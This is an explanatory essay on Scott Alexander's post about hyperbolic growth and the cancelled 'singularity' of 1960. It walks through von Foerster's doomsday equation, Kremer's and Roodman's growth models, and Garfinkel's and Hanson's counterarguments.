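# Scott Alexander's "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" and hyperbolic growth forecasting

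## What the post argues and the equation behind it

In November 1960, *Science* published a paper giving Friday 13 November 2026 as the day the human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had since the time of Christ. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and extrapolated it. That day has now passed, and world population is about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Demographers in dozens of countries now worry about a shortage of births.

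The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander started from the paper in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, posted on his site Slate Star Codex on 22 April 2019. He argues that world output followed the same kind of accelerating curve for most of history, that population and output both departed from it around 1960, and that artificial intelligence could return output to it. A singularity here is the date at which such a curve reaches infinity, but the word also refers to the technological upheaval some people expect around then. Alexander labelled the post "very speculative", especially its last two parts. He wrote that most of the good ideas came from a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and that any errors were his own.

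### Growth that depends on size

Ordinary compound growth is exponential. The percentage rate stays the same, and so does the doubling time: at 3% a year a quantity doubles about every 23 years for as long as the growth lasts. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself goes up as the quantity gets bigger. One equation covers both cases:

growth rate = a × size^B

The constant a sets the scale, and B is the growth exponent. When B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. Some authors use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to size, but the broader sense includes every B above 0.

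The wider sense is the useful one because any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. Suppose the current growth rate is g. When the size rises by a small percentage, the growth rate rises by B times that percentage. It follows from calculus that the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by B every year. The reciprocal starts at 1/g, so it reaches zero after 1/(B × g) years, when both the growth rate and the size become infinite.

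For a quantity now growing at 3% a year, the rule gives these results:

| B | First doubling takes | Growth rate after it | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 3% | never |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 4.4% | 61 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 6% | 33 years |

With B = 1, the second doubling takes about eight years and the third about four, and the infinite series of doublings takes 33 years in total. The figure of 0.55 is David Roodman's estimate for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. Roodman, who studied the long-run record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the estimate in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he also pointed out that an exponent between 0 and 1 still leads to a singularity.

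Nobody expects infinite people or goods, so the equation must stop describing the world at some point before that date.

### The 1960 paper

Biologists usually assume that as a population grows, more animals compete for the same food, so the growth rate drops and numbers level off along an S-shaped curve, as they do for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed the reverse for humans. They argued that creatures have to compete with one another if they cannot communicate, but form coalitions if they can, until in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. Extra people then make the coalition more versatile, hazards do less damage, living conditions improve, and the growth rate per head rises with population. They wrote this rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population, which is the growth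 equation with B equal to 1/k.

To test it they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and then threw out any that looked like copies of another. A least-squares fit gave:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (years left)^0.99

The formula counts the years left until 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Since k is 0.99, B is about 1.01, very close to the proportional case. The root mean square error was about 7%. For November 1960, with 66 years left, the formula gives 2.8 billion people; the actual population was roughly 3 billion.

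The paper's equation 8 gives the time a population needs to double as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × years left. With k at 0.99, the coefficient in brackets is 0.503, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. In November 1960, the next doubling was therefore 33 years away. Equation 13 has the coefficient as 0.445, which does not match equation 8 and would make the wait 29 years.

The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and pointed to the margin of five and a half years on either side. Even the late end of that margin, in 2032, leaves the forecast very little room. The formula gives 179 billion people with one year to go, and if the countdown ran to 2032 instead, with the other constants unchanged, it would give about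 33 billion now.

It is harder to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the rest, because he never dropped the act. The paper predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will have plenty to eat but "will be squeezed to death." *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), recounts that he had trained as a magician in Austria, and he stayed in character when he answered critics in *Science*. But Time's report from the period, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, already told readers that he did not believe in infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to population control. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model forward, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's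 limits did.

The last page of the paper supports this. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, to hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. It lists heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals then current. It is unclear from the text whether the peoplo-stat would rely on voluntary birth control or coercion. MacEachern found one clue in von Foerster's papers, a letter from a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia who wanted the legal right to decide how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it. Cohen's complaint to Gibbs that von Foerster never allowed for people choosing smaller families is therefore a little unfair to him, although the equation does leave that choice out.

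### Inventors in place of coalitions

Alexander retells the paper, in what he calls a loose adaptation, with technology at the centre. He imagines an island with enough coconuts for 100 people, where the population stays at 100. If the islanders learn to farm the trees better, the island can feed 200, and if they learn to fish, it can feed thousands. In each case, births soon raise the population to the new limit, so population grows as fast as productivity. Productivity grows through inventions, and each person has a small chance of making one. A bigger population therefore produces more inventions, which allow the population to grow further.

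Alexander's worked example is the B = 1 case over a longer timescale. It starts with 100 million people in AD 1. The first doubling takes a thousand years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750, 1.6 billion in 1875, and infinity by about 2000.

Alexander gives two reasons why population stopped following the curve. Humans can only breed so fast, whatever their resources, and in the twentieth century people began to have fewer children than they could feed, which demographers call the demographic transition. He dates the break to 1961, the year after the paper came out, but MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

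The 1960 paper contains little of this mechanism. It describes people communicating and forming coalitions, but none of its equations represents inventors, and it uses "productivity" to mean births minus deaths per head. Technology comes in only afterwards. Because population had kept to the curve through several technological revolutions, the authors inferred that people had always managed to develop the technology they needed to feed themselves. According to Open Philanthropy, the economist Michael Kremer introduced the idea of technology as a product of the system itself to this line of work in 1993.

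Alexander also writes that the equation predicted population almost perfectly from the Stone Age on, but the paper's population estimates start at the time of Christ. Von Foerster and his colleagues did run the formula backwards for fun, and got about 200,000 people a million years ago and the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They warned that the assumption that people communicate with each other loses its meaning that far back.

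The switch of mechanism matters because the post's conclusion about AI depends on it. There is an obvious reason why buying research machines would bring acceleration back if it comes from the number of inventors, but not if it comes from people pooling their efforts against nature.

### The doubling-time chart

The second part of the post moves from population to output. Its main chart plots how long the world economy took to double, at dates from prehistory onwards, against the number of years before 2020, with both scales logarithmic. The points run down close to a straight line that heads for the early twenty-first century. An Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern methods could have drawn the line from the data of the day, Alexander writes, and would have landed within a century or two of the same date. (The 1960 paper makes a similar boast in more careful terms: Charlemagne could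 have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.)

Around 1960 the points stop falling and level off. Alexander describes the period since then as "constant, boring 2% GDP growth". Two percent is low for the world as a whole, since Open Philanthropy reports that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which takes about 3.7% a year. His argument doesn't depend on the exact rate, though, because any constant rate means B = 0, and then there is no date at which anything becomes infinite.

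Alexander's explanation is that growth in output depends on technology, technology depends on the number of people, and the number of people stopped accelerating. He makes the same case for income per person with a second chart, which he calls "really sketchy" because incomes before 1650 kept rising and falling back, and he plotted only the rises. That selection makes the chart weak evidence. He also grants that the fit between population and technology is loose, and expects it to hold only at the scale of orders of magnitude, because most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off early, a growing share of people there work as researchers, and the easy discoveries are made first.

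The main chart drew a sharper objection on LessWrong, a discussion forum that also carried the post. One reader pointed out that the chart's shape depends on counting back from 2020. That puts 1960 and 2000 at 60 and 20, a ratio of three, which appears as a wide gap on a logarithmic scale. Counting back from 2100 puts them at 140 and 100, and the gap shrinks to less than a third of its former width. When the reader redrew the chart with 2050 and with 2100, the recent points bunched up so closely that a straight line could pass more or less through them all, which leaves hardly any cancellation to explain.

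Von Foerster and his colleagues had seen the same problem and noted that data of this kind fall on a straight line only if the end date is right. They therefore estimated the date from the data, along with their other two constants, whereas Alexander simply picked a year.

He answered that the layout had made the most sense to him, and he linked to a version by Christiano with the logarithm of GDP on the horizontal axis, which he said shows the same pattern. This is a good answer to the complaint about the axis. In logarithms the growth equation becomes log(growth rate) = log(a) + B × log(size), a straight line of slope B that does not depend on dates. If growth stops accelerating, the line goes flat at a certain size of economy, and the choice of end year can't hide or create that bend. But changing the axis does not address the same reader's other complaint, that the chart left out points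 near AD 1, points from the 1100s and 1200s, and the periods in which the economy shrank.

### From more people to richer people

Alexander's line for the world stays straight until 1960, without the kink one would expect at the Industrial Revolution. A similar chart for Britain shows no kink either. Alexander adopts Christiano's explanation that the familiar graph of output, flat for millennia and then almost vertical, is a hyperbola plotted on ordinary axes, and that one equation can produce both the flat part and the steep part. In this account, industry changed how the extra output was used.

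Before then the world lived in a Malthusian regime, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, in which extra output led to more people and income per person stayed near subsistence. Alexander says that an Israelite shepherd, a Roman farmer and a medieval serf all owned about the same amount. The exceptions followed disasters such as the Black Death of 1348–49, which raised incomes by leaving each survivor more land. In southern Europe the population recovered and incomes fell again, as Malthus would have predicted. In northern Europe incomes stayed up, and Alexander suggests two reasons: a custom of late marriage that kept families small, and further plagues through to 1665. On the plague explanation, the English of 1500 were still in the Malthusian trap, but frequent deaths kept the population too low for incomes to fall back.

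Escape came around 1650, when England's population and incomes began to rise together. Christiano's theory is that technology had begun to advance faster than people could multiply. The growth rate on a hyperbola keeps rising, while the human birth rate has a ceiling, so output eventually had to grow faster than population, and the surplus raised incomes. Total output could have followed the same hyperbola throughout.

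Alexander finds the idea fascinating but treats it cautiously. He says it depends on eyeballing graphs after "a lot of weird transformations" and on dismissing many outliers. When he plots the British data another way, the supposed contrast between total output and income per person is much harder to see. A hyperbola fits Britain only for a middle period that starts around 1650, and he ends that period at about 1850 in one paragraph and about 1900 in another. The theory also has a timing problem. If some of the extra output had been going into higher incomes since 1650, the feedback loop from output to people to inventions was already weakening three centuries before the world chart levels off. World population kept accelerating in the meantime, which may be enough to resolve the problem, but the post does not work this out.

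### Turning money into researchers

The last part of the post applies the loop to the future. Industry made up for the shortage of people with machines, such as tractors that let one farmer do the work of many, but "tractors can't invent things". Previously, more money meant more food, more food meant more people, and some of those people had new ideas. A modern economy can send a larger share of its young people to college, but it has no other dependable way to turn wealth into researchers, so growth continues but no longer speeds up.

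AI might restore the feedback loop that existed when economic growth produced more people. If money can buy computers that can do research, then faster growth pays for more research, which makes growth faster still. In Alexander's view, the machines would not have to be much smarter than humans, as long as the computing power available for research in a field increases with the money available. He assumes that another bottleneck would eventually appear, "but things could get very strange before that happens". Economists and AI researchers have since argued at length over where that bottleneck lies.

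A commenter who worked in energy storage remarked that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did any research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth, which needs research to speed up without limit as spending rises. An AI assistant doesn't allow that, because if one AI doubles a scientist's progress, a second one will not triple it. In the growth equation, such a tool raises a and leaves B at zero.

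## The case for a single accelerating trend

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave a formal version of the coconut island story 26 years before Alexander's post. It combined two old ideas: technology limits the number of people the land can feed, and a bigger population contains more people who might invent something. Together they predict hyperbolic growth, which Kremer tested against a million years of population estimates.

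### Kremer's model

The model starts from what an economy can produce:

output = technology × people^(1 − f) × land^f

Here f is land's share of output. Kremer thought a third was a generous figure for it, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. Land can't grow, so he sets it to 1. Dividing by the number of people gives:

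income per person = technology ÷ people^f

More people on the same land means less for each of them, unless technology improves.

Next comes Malthus. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it, so income keeps returning to that level. (It need not be bare physical survival, and it can differ between countries.) With income constant, people^f has to rise in step with technology, which means that:

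population growth = technology growth ÷ f

If f is a third, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people at the same average income. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, call this growth in population without growth in income the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory.

The last part is where inventions come from. An idea costs the same to produce whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so:

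technology growth = g × people

where g is research productivity per person. Putting this into the population equation gives:

population growth = (g ÷ f) × people

This is the growth equation with B = 1, the curve that von Foerster had fitted without an economic theory behind it.

In the model, a larger population should speed up growth in the world as a whole, or in places with no contact with the rest of it. Populous countries need not grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. In Kremer's example, Belgium could use inventions from at least as many people as Zaire could.

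### When ideas get harder to find

Technology did not grow faster and faster after the Second World War, although there were many more people. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general research equation for this reason, and Kremer adopted it. Written in terms of growth rates, it is:

technology growth = δ × people^λ × technology^(−β)

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up as population grows. It is 1 in the simple model, less than 1 if inventors duplicate one another's work, and more than 1 if they learn from one another or if a larger market rewards them better. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every 1% rise in technology lowers its growth rate by about 1%.

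In the Malthusian regime technology is proportional to people^f, so technology^(−β) is proportional to people^(−βf). Population growth is still technology growth divided by f, so it is proportional to people^(λ − βf). The growth exponent is therefore:

B = λ − βf

Growth is hyperbolic only if λ is greater than βf, where f is land's share. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if βf is larger, growth slows as the population rises. A small land share makes hyperbolic growth more likely because a slight improvement in technology then feeds many more people, and the larger population makes up for new ideas being harder to find. With λ and β both at 1, B is about 0.67 when f is a third and 0.9 when it is a tenth.

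The same equation can produce steady growth in modern times. Once extra income no longer leads to extra children, population stops following technology. If population instead grows at a constant rate, technology growth settles at λ/β times that rate, where the extra people just offset the extra difficulty of research. Kremer assumed that technology now grows at 2% a year and population in research-intensive economies at 1%, that B was 1 in the past, and that f is a third. These assumptions give λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. Two conditions can nearly always be solved for two unknowns, so this doesn't prove the theory, but it does mean that steady growth today is compatible with one research process throughout.

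Kremer explains the change of regime much as Christiano does. Technology eventually advances faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise. Kremer adds that people start having fewer children once their income passes a certain level. On this view, the feedback loop between population and technology itself caused population growth to slow.

A critic could explain hyperbolic growth without the number of inventors, but that model doesn't fit postwar growth. If λ is 0 and β is −3, existing technology alone speeds up further progress, and B is still 1 when f is a third. According to Kremer, technology roughly doubled in the postwar period. Under this model, that would have multiplied technology's growth rate by eight, but no increase close to that occurred.

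### Two tests on the historical record

Kremer's first test uses population estimates from the ecologist Edward Deevey for the time before 10,000 BC, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* for 10,000 BC to 1900, and mostly from the United Nations for later years. The estimates cover 37 intervals, and for each one Kremer compared the population at the start with the average growth rate over the interval.

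In Kremer's regression, each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model predicts, and the line explained 92% of the variation. Starting the data in 200 BC hardly changed the results. When Kremer gave long intervals more weight, the slope barely changed, at 0.50, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Three other compilations of world population also showed faster growth at higher population. When he estimated the exponent instead of fixing it at 1, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data stopped in 1960, and he advised treating those figures with caution.

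Random errors in the data should have made it harder to find that larger populations grow faster. If a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too high, which makes small populations appear to grow fast. But in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argues that the ancient figures are too poor to support the result at all.

Kremer denied that the pattern comes only from the industrial period. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Growth accelerated, but less than his straight line relating growth to population implies. The line predicts annual growth of about 0.09% for the 170 million people alive in AD 1 and nearly 0.29% for the 545 million alive in 1600, and actual growth over those sixteen centuries was below even the lower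 figure. The Black Death, the Mongol conquests and other disasters explain some of the shortfall, but the recent points strongly influence a regression like this.

The second test compares regions rather than tracking change over time. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

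Among regions separated by the sea, the larger ones had more advanced technology by 1500. The Old World had the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the Aztec and Mayan calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a way of making fire, and they had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

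If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four surviving societies would come out in this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. Kremer then tried to predict the population densities as well, setting the model's growth constant so that it gave the right answer for the Old World:

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
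|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly leaves Australia and Tasmania close to their starting density of 0.031, even though Australia has more than a hundred times as much land. But it underestimates the density of the Americas by a factor of six, and it needs a growth constant about six times the one from the regression. Kremer suggests several possible causes, such as too low an estimate for 10,000 BC and the inclusion of sub-Saharan Africa in the Old World. In any case, five places are too few to support a strong conclusion. A large landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking regardless of the number of inventors.

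### Roodman's random shocks

Kremer used population, the measure that has fit the trend worst since 1960. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses gross world product (GWP) instead. Its series runs from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people living on $400 a year produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. The early population figures, like Kremer's, come from McEvedy and Jones, and estimated income per person stays between $400 and $470 until after AD 1000. For most of its length, the series is Kremer's population curve multiplied by a nearly constant income, so it isn't independent evidence.

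What Roodman added was a proper treatment of chance. His equation is roughly:

growth rate = a × GWP^B − depreciation + random shocks

A shock in this model has lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate, and an early invention raises it, so runs of the model can differ widely. In one of the twenty runs that Roodman plotted in his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

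Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the median year in which GWP reaches infinity is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That margin covers only uncertainty about the median, not the random variation among individual histories. The chance of never reaching infinity is one in 10^69, which is so small only because the model assumes the equation will hold forever.

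The sign of the exponent B is much more certain than its size. Other choices of data give a B between 0.43 and 0.63 and a median date between 2041 and 2073. Lowering or raising the early figures by the full margin of uncertainty moves the date only to 2050 or 2043. But when Roodman stopped the data in 2000 and used a rival series by the economist Brad DeLong, the median date was 2022, which has already passed. For population alone, he gets a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's figure, and growth reaches infinity in 2175.

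### Where the model is surprised

Checking a model against the data it was fitted to is a weak test. So for each date from 1600 onwards, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and calculated the percentile at which the actual figure fell among the model's simulations. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the range Roodman's model predicted. He found 1870 and 1913 above the 90th as well, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. The chance that any three given dates would all land above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's line that runs through the Industrial Revolution without a kink. All four observations since 1990, by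 contrast, are surprisingly low.

The low values matter a good deal for the date of 2047. Roodman's model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. With GWP at its 2019 level, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% in 2020, whereas his figures show that the world economy grew by 2.9% in 2019.

The rule from the start of the report shows how much this changes the forecast. With B at 0.55 and growth at 7%, the time to infinity is 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or about 26 years. (The random shocks account for most of the small difference from 2047.) With growth at 3%, it is about 61 years, which puts infinity around 2080. The long-run trend is the same in both cases, and the dates differ only because the first forecast starts from the growth the curve predicts and the second from the growth that took place.

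The gap opened gradually. Here is actual growth in Roodman's series beside the rate that his fitted equation gives for the first year of each period:

| Period | Actual growth a year | Fitted rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

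Growth during the postwar boom was far above the fitted rate. It fell below that rate only in the 1980s, two decades after the year in Alexander's title. The gap has widened since then, mainly because the fitted rate kept rising.

### Steady growth as the special case

The case so far rests on a curve and some doubtful numbers, but Roodman also makes a theoretical argument. Economists' standard growth model, which goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s, treats the economy as a factory that turns labour, capital, skills and technology into output. Some of the output pays for more capital and skills. Solow assumed that labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and this assumption keeps the whole economy's growth steady.

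In Roodman's model, an economy also invests output in labour and technology. He illustrates the result with an economy that has one unit of everything and produces one unit of output. If it doubles its labour, capital and skills in one generation, output doubles. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples to 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1, rising from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next round it rises 49-fold, to 1,764.

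In the full version, growth is almost never constant. The economy either decays or explodes, and for plausible values it usually explodes. It can explode even while ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's worked example, the inputs that output can expand have a combined share of 0.9, and natural resources have 0.1. In the notation used for Kremer, λ is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so growth explodes for any β below 9. β appears to be about 3, based on American data for 1930 to 2015.

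Most of this apparently wide margin depends on higher output producing more people. If population changes independently of output, as it has since the demographic transition, labour's share of 0.3 moves to the inputs that output can't expand. Then λ is 0.6, f is 0.4, and the limit on β falls from 9 to about 1.5, which puts the American figure on the stable side. Roodman's theoretical result therefore holds up well for the Malthusian past but much less well for the present.

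He replies that steady growth needs an explanation too. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and no theory explains that as simply as the feedback loop explains acceleration. Jones proposes steady population growth as the explanation, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. That decline weakens Jones's explanation less than it seems to, because by Kremer's reasoning Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world.

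### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities never exist in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A model that reaches infinity has left the range in which it works, and a factor it omits, once negligible, has begun to matter.

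He names three candidates, including time and behaviour. The equations treat innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly, whereas real inventions take a while to adopt. Such delays rule out infinite output but would still allow enormous output, and he considers AI the most plausible route to that. The model also fixes the shares of output that people invest, whereas real people would change them as their world changed.

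Third, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. In the simulation, the extra resources make output explode about a thousand years earlier, but the explosion then exhausts them and output falls to zero. An accelerating model can therefore match the past without forecasting infinite output, so the absurdity of an infinite forecast is not enough reason to reject all such models.

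Roodman's own conclusion is more about instability than dates. In 2020, the conventional expectation was that world growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. He sees the long record as a reason to widen that range in both directions, to include an economic explosion, a collapse, or some mixture of the two.

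## The case against a single trend and against the date 1960

In *1960*, Alexander wrote that economic progress formed "a near-perfect straight line" for all of human history. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, tests the idea that the growth rate of world output tended to rise in proportion to output from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel cites Alexander's post as a particularly clear summary of this idea, but he found very little evidence for it. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view we can't tell from the records whether this continued an old trend or was a one-off change.

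### What the early figures can support

Kremer and Roodman both depend on estimates of ancient population, and Garfinkel's main complaint is that many of these estimates are guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

He fitted the growth equation to the population figures anyway, starting in 10,000 BC and progressively adding later dates. With the data up to 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth (B = 0). B was clearly above zero only once he included data up to about 1750. Giving long intervals more weight made B positive for most of the record, but this result was mainly due to one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when people first took up farming, and it disappeared when that interval was removed.

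Kremer's regression covered the whole record, including the twentieth century. Garfinkel objects that such a regression can't distinguish a steady trend from a single jump. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a constant 2% a year afterwards, small populations would go with slow growth and large ones with fast growth, so the regression would give a B above zero even if population size had no effect on growth. Roodman thought this was unfair to Kremer, who had also checked that his errors looked random. A curve of the wrong shape tends to miss in the same direction several times in a row, which Kremer's check should reveal, but it may not reveal much with only 37 intervals, many of them based on guesses.

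Roodman's better objection was that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B is 1, while the question in his title depends on whether B is above 0. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and explained that he had started out with B = 1 and only partly rewritten the document. For the period before 1700, his regression's range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value of 1 but allows exponential growth and many accelerating curves.

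Christiano offered a simpler argument for acceleration. He took population to have grown fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, which is far too much. Kremer's figures show slower growth, but even their rate from AD 1 to 1600 would mean a 1,450-fold increase over those ten thousand years. The standard estimates put the increase at about 40-fold, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

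The weak point in this argument is the estimate of the population in AD 1. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which isn't very different from 40-fold given that nobody knows how many people were alive in 10,000 BC. Christiano thought an error that large was quite plausible, and provisionally stopped counting the period as evidence for his side.

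Archaeology provides a more independent measure. Researchers count the radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains from each period and use the count as a rough guide to population. Most of the regional graphs that Garfinkel examined show a sharp surge, often followed by a flat stretch or a decline. Archaeologists tend to attribute the surge to the start of intensive agriculture in the region. Christiano replied that steady acceleration with large random shocks would also produce surges, and that people seemed to have dated "intensive agriculture" by looking for the surge. Garfinkel couldn't rule this out. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

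### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a break

Kremer's theory has a problem even if the population figures are right. It produces hyperbolic growth only when λ is greater than βf, and Garfinkel found that newer data on a key parameter may remove the effect. Kremer's assumptions implied a β (how fast ideas get harder to find) of 0.6, but the American data put it at about 3.1. If λ is 1 and land's share f is a third, then:

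B = 1 − 3.1 × ⅓ ≈ −0.03

That is approximately exponential growth. But B is very sensitive to land's share, and Kremer considered a third a high estimate. B is about 0.4 if the share is a fifth and about 0.7 if it is a tenth. The calculation also applies a number measured in an economy with many research laboratories to Bronze Age farmers, so it weakens Kremer's derivation without refuting it.

Garfinkel also doubts that inventions drove most growth before industrialization. Based on his reading about China between AD 200 and 1800, he attributes much of the growth there to new crops (early-ripening rice from Champa, then plants from the Americas), to turning marshes into paddies and terracing hills, and to wider markets. Roodman answered that economists use "technology" for anything that gets more output from the same inputs, including institutions and culture, and that a bigger population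 also tries out more of those. This is a fair reading of Kremer's equations, but it makes "inventors" a misleading name for what they describe.

Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback loop began. In Robert Allen's account, which he gives as an example, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth building, and those machines led to sustained innovation. Garfinkel thinks population size doesn't easily explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. China had roughly thirty times Britain's population and similarly advanced technology, yet historians typically see negligible technological progress there at the time.

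Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole, so it doesn't have to predict which country industrialises first. Christiano treats Britain's lead as noise. In models like Roodman's, he says, random shocks shifted events in that era by around 500 years, so it wouldn't be very surprising if China had industrialised a few centuries after Europe. Garfinkel replied that China wasn't heading towards industrialisation. Its population surge owed a lot to crops from the Americas, and by one set of estimates its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought China had a good chance of rapid innovation within another 500 years. If chance can shift events by centuries, China's example doesn't refute the model, but the model can't explain why industry began when and where it did.

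### Hanson's growth modes

The neatest alternative to a hyperbola, in Garfinkel's view, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson divided history into eras that each have their own constant growth rate. He took Brad DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the earliest ones with figures from genetic research, which start with about ten thousand people two million years ago. His preferred fit, in the version of May 2000, has three modes:

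| Mode | Output doubles every | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date for industry looks absurd, but it follows from how Hanson joins the modes:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the bigger mode, and if a is close to 0, the change is gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming and received workers from it. In 2000 the world was therefore still partway through the change to industry, with output doubling about every 15 years. A doubling time of 6.3 years would mean growth of nearly 12% a year. World growth has moved further from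 that rate since the 1960s, and Christiano points out that the slowdown is also unexpected under Hanson's model.

Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, his curve has eight adjustable parameters, and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Christiano's main argument against the exponential view is that extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so we should expect a better fit from a model that has them. He adds that separate exponentials fit the data after 1500 "terribly", although these are the best data available. Hanson's own first attempt supports Christiano. It added exponentials together and needed a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, that seemed only to smooth the path into the industrial era.

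Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that crops from the Americas distorted growth after 1500. Both points are reasonable, but they make a phase transition hard to test, because almost any curve could be consistent with one.

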